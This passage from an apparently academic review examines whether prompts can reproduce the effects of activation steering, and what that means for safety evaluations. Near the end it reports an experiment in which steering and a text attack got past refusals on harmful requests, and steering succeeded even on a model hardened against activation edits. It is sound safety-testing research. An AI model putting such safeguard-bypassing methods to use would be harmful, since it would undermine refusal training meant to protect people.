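small, even if $\tilde h$ and $f_l(x)$ are far apart. For example, if a tester doubles the length of the final state, probably no prompt produces the result exactly, but normalization removes the difference before the model makes its prediction.

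In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call a departure from natural states harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural states don't. They tested three common ways of editing activations, and all three moved the states away from the natural distribution, even when the model gave the intended answers. A pernicious edit can produce the expected answer through unusual pathways, or change the model's behaviour only in situations nobody has tested.

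We can't tell from the answer alone which kind of departure has occurred. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network there is no ground truth about which edits succeed for the right reason. This limits what we can conclude from Akar's result. The steered and prompted models both answer in German, but they might behave differently in ways the experiment didn't measure.

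*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large classes of steering vectors have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. A prompt can therefore reproduce a steered behaviour by approaching any state in a large set, which makes the behaviour easier to produce than the theorems about exact states suggest.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats prompting and steering as two ways to change a model's belief in a concept, such as a persona. Examples in the prompt provide evidence for the concept, while steering changes its prior probability. On a suitable scale, the two effects are additive. As examples are added, the persona appears suddenly rather than gradually, and stronger steering changes the number of examples needed by a predictable amount.

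Prompts and steering can have equivalent effects on behaviour even if no list of examples reproduces the exact internal states that steering creates. Mishra and colleagues object that this mismatch rules out equivalence, but it only rules out equivalence of the internal states. If ten examples and a certain steering strength make a persona equally likely, a tester can predict from the steered model roughly how the prompted one will act in that respect, but can't assume that everything else inside the two models is the same.

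Adding a token to a prompt can have the same effect on an attention head as steering a token already there. An attention head computes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Suppose one token has value 2 and weight 1, and someone adds a prompt token with value 6 and weight 3. Together the two tokens have a total weight of 4 and an average value of $(1 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 6)/4 = 5$. Steering the original token to value 5 and weight 4 has exactly the same effect on the head.

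Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove that under certain conditions, some steering vector has the same effect as any given added prompt token if everything else in the layer stays fixed. The same vector also works for many other positions that read from the steered token. For the rest, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the positions where it works. Matching several prompt tokens at once is usually less accurate, and they don't claim that the match extends to a whole model. Their result shows that steering can imitate a prompt, but safety tests need the converse, that a prompt can imitate any given steering vector, which the result doesn't show.

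Typical steering doesn't closely imitate the effect of a prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how an added instruction changes the activations at each token of a response. The change was large at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They trained small add-on models to predict how strongly to steer at each token, and these outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks.

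The path an edit takes also affects the model's outputs. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Suppose a model's states for the seven days lie roughly on a ring. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the ring, through states that don't represent any day. Steering along a curve fitted to the model's natural states led to outputs that looked more like natural ones than those from steering in a straight line.

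Edits of these two kinds are probably closer to states that prompts can produce, which is a reason to prefer them when testing what users could cause. But a curve fitted to ordinary inputs, like the natural range, may miss states that an adversary's prompt can produce.

### Separate results for steering and prompts

Mishra and colleagues recommend that safety tests separately report how easily someone can control a model from inside and how easily someone can exploit it through prompts. This recommendation doesn't depend on whether a prompt can reproduce a steered state exactly. If people can use a model only through a chat window, the result for prompts is the one that matters.

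An experiment on seven models compared steering with a simple text attack on 572 harmful requests. In six of the models, the text attack succeeded on 77 to almost 100 percent of requests and steering on 98 to 100 percent. The seventh was a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose developers had trained it to withstand edits to its activations. The text attack never succeeded on this model, but steering succeeded on 91 percent of requests. Every reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, so these rates probably overstate how much real help the models gave.

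A single score would not show the difference in the seventh model. But the zero comes from one simple attack, and a better attack might succeed. Even with the theorems, a low score doesn't guarantee that no prompt can cause the harm, because a prompt can cause it through a state that no steering vector produces.
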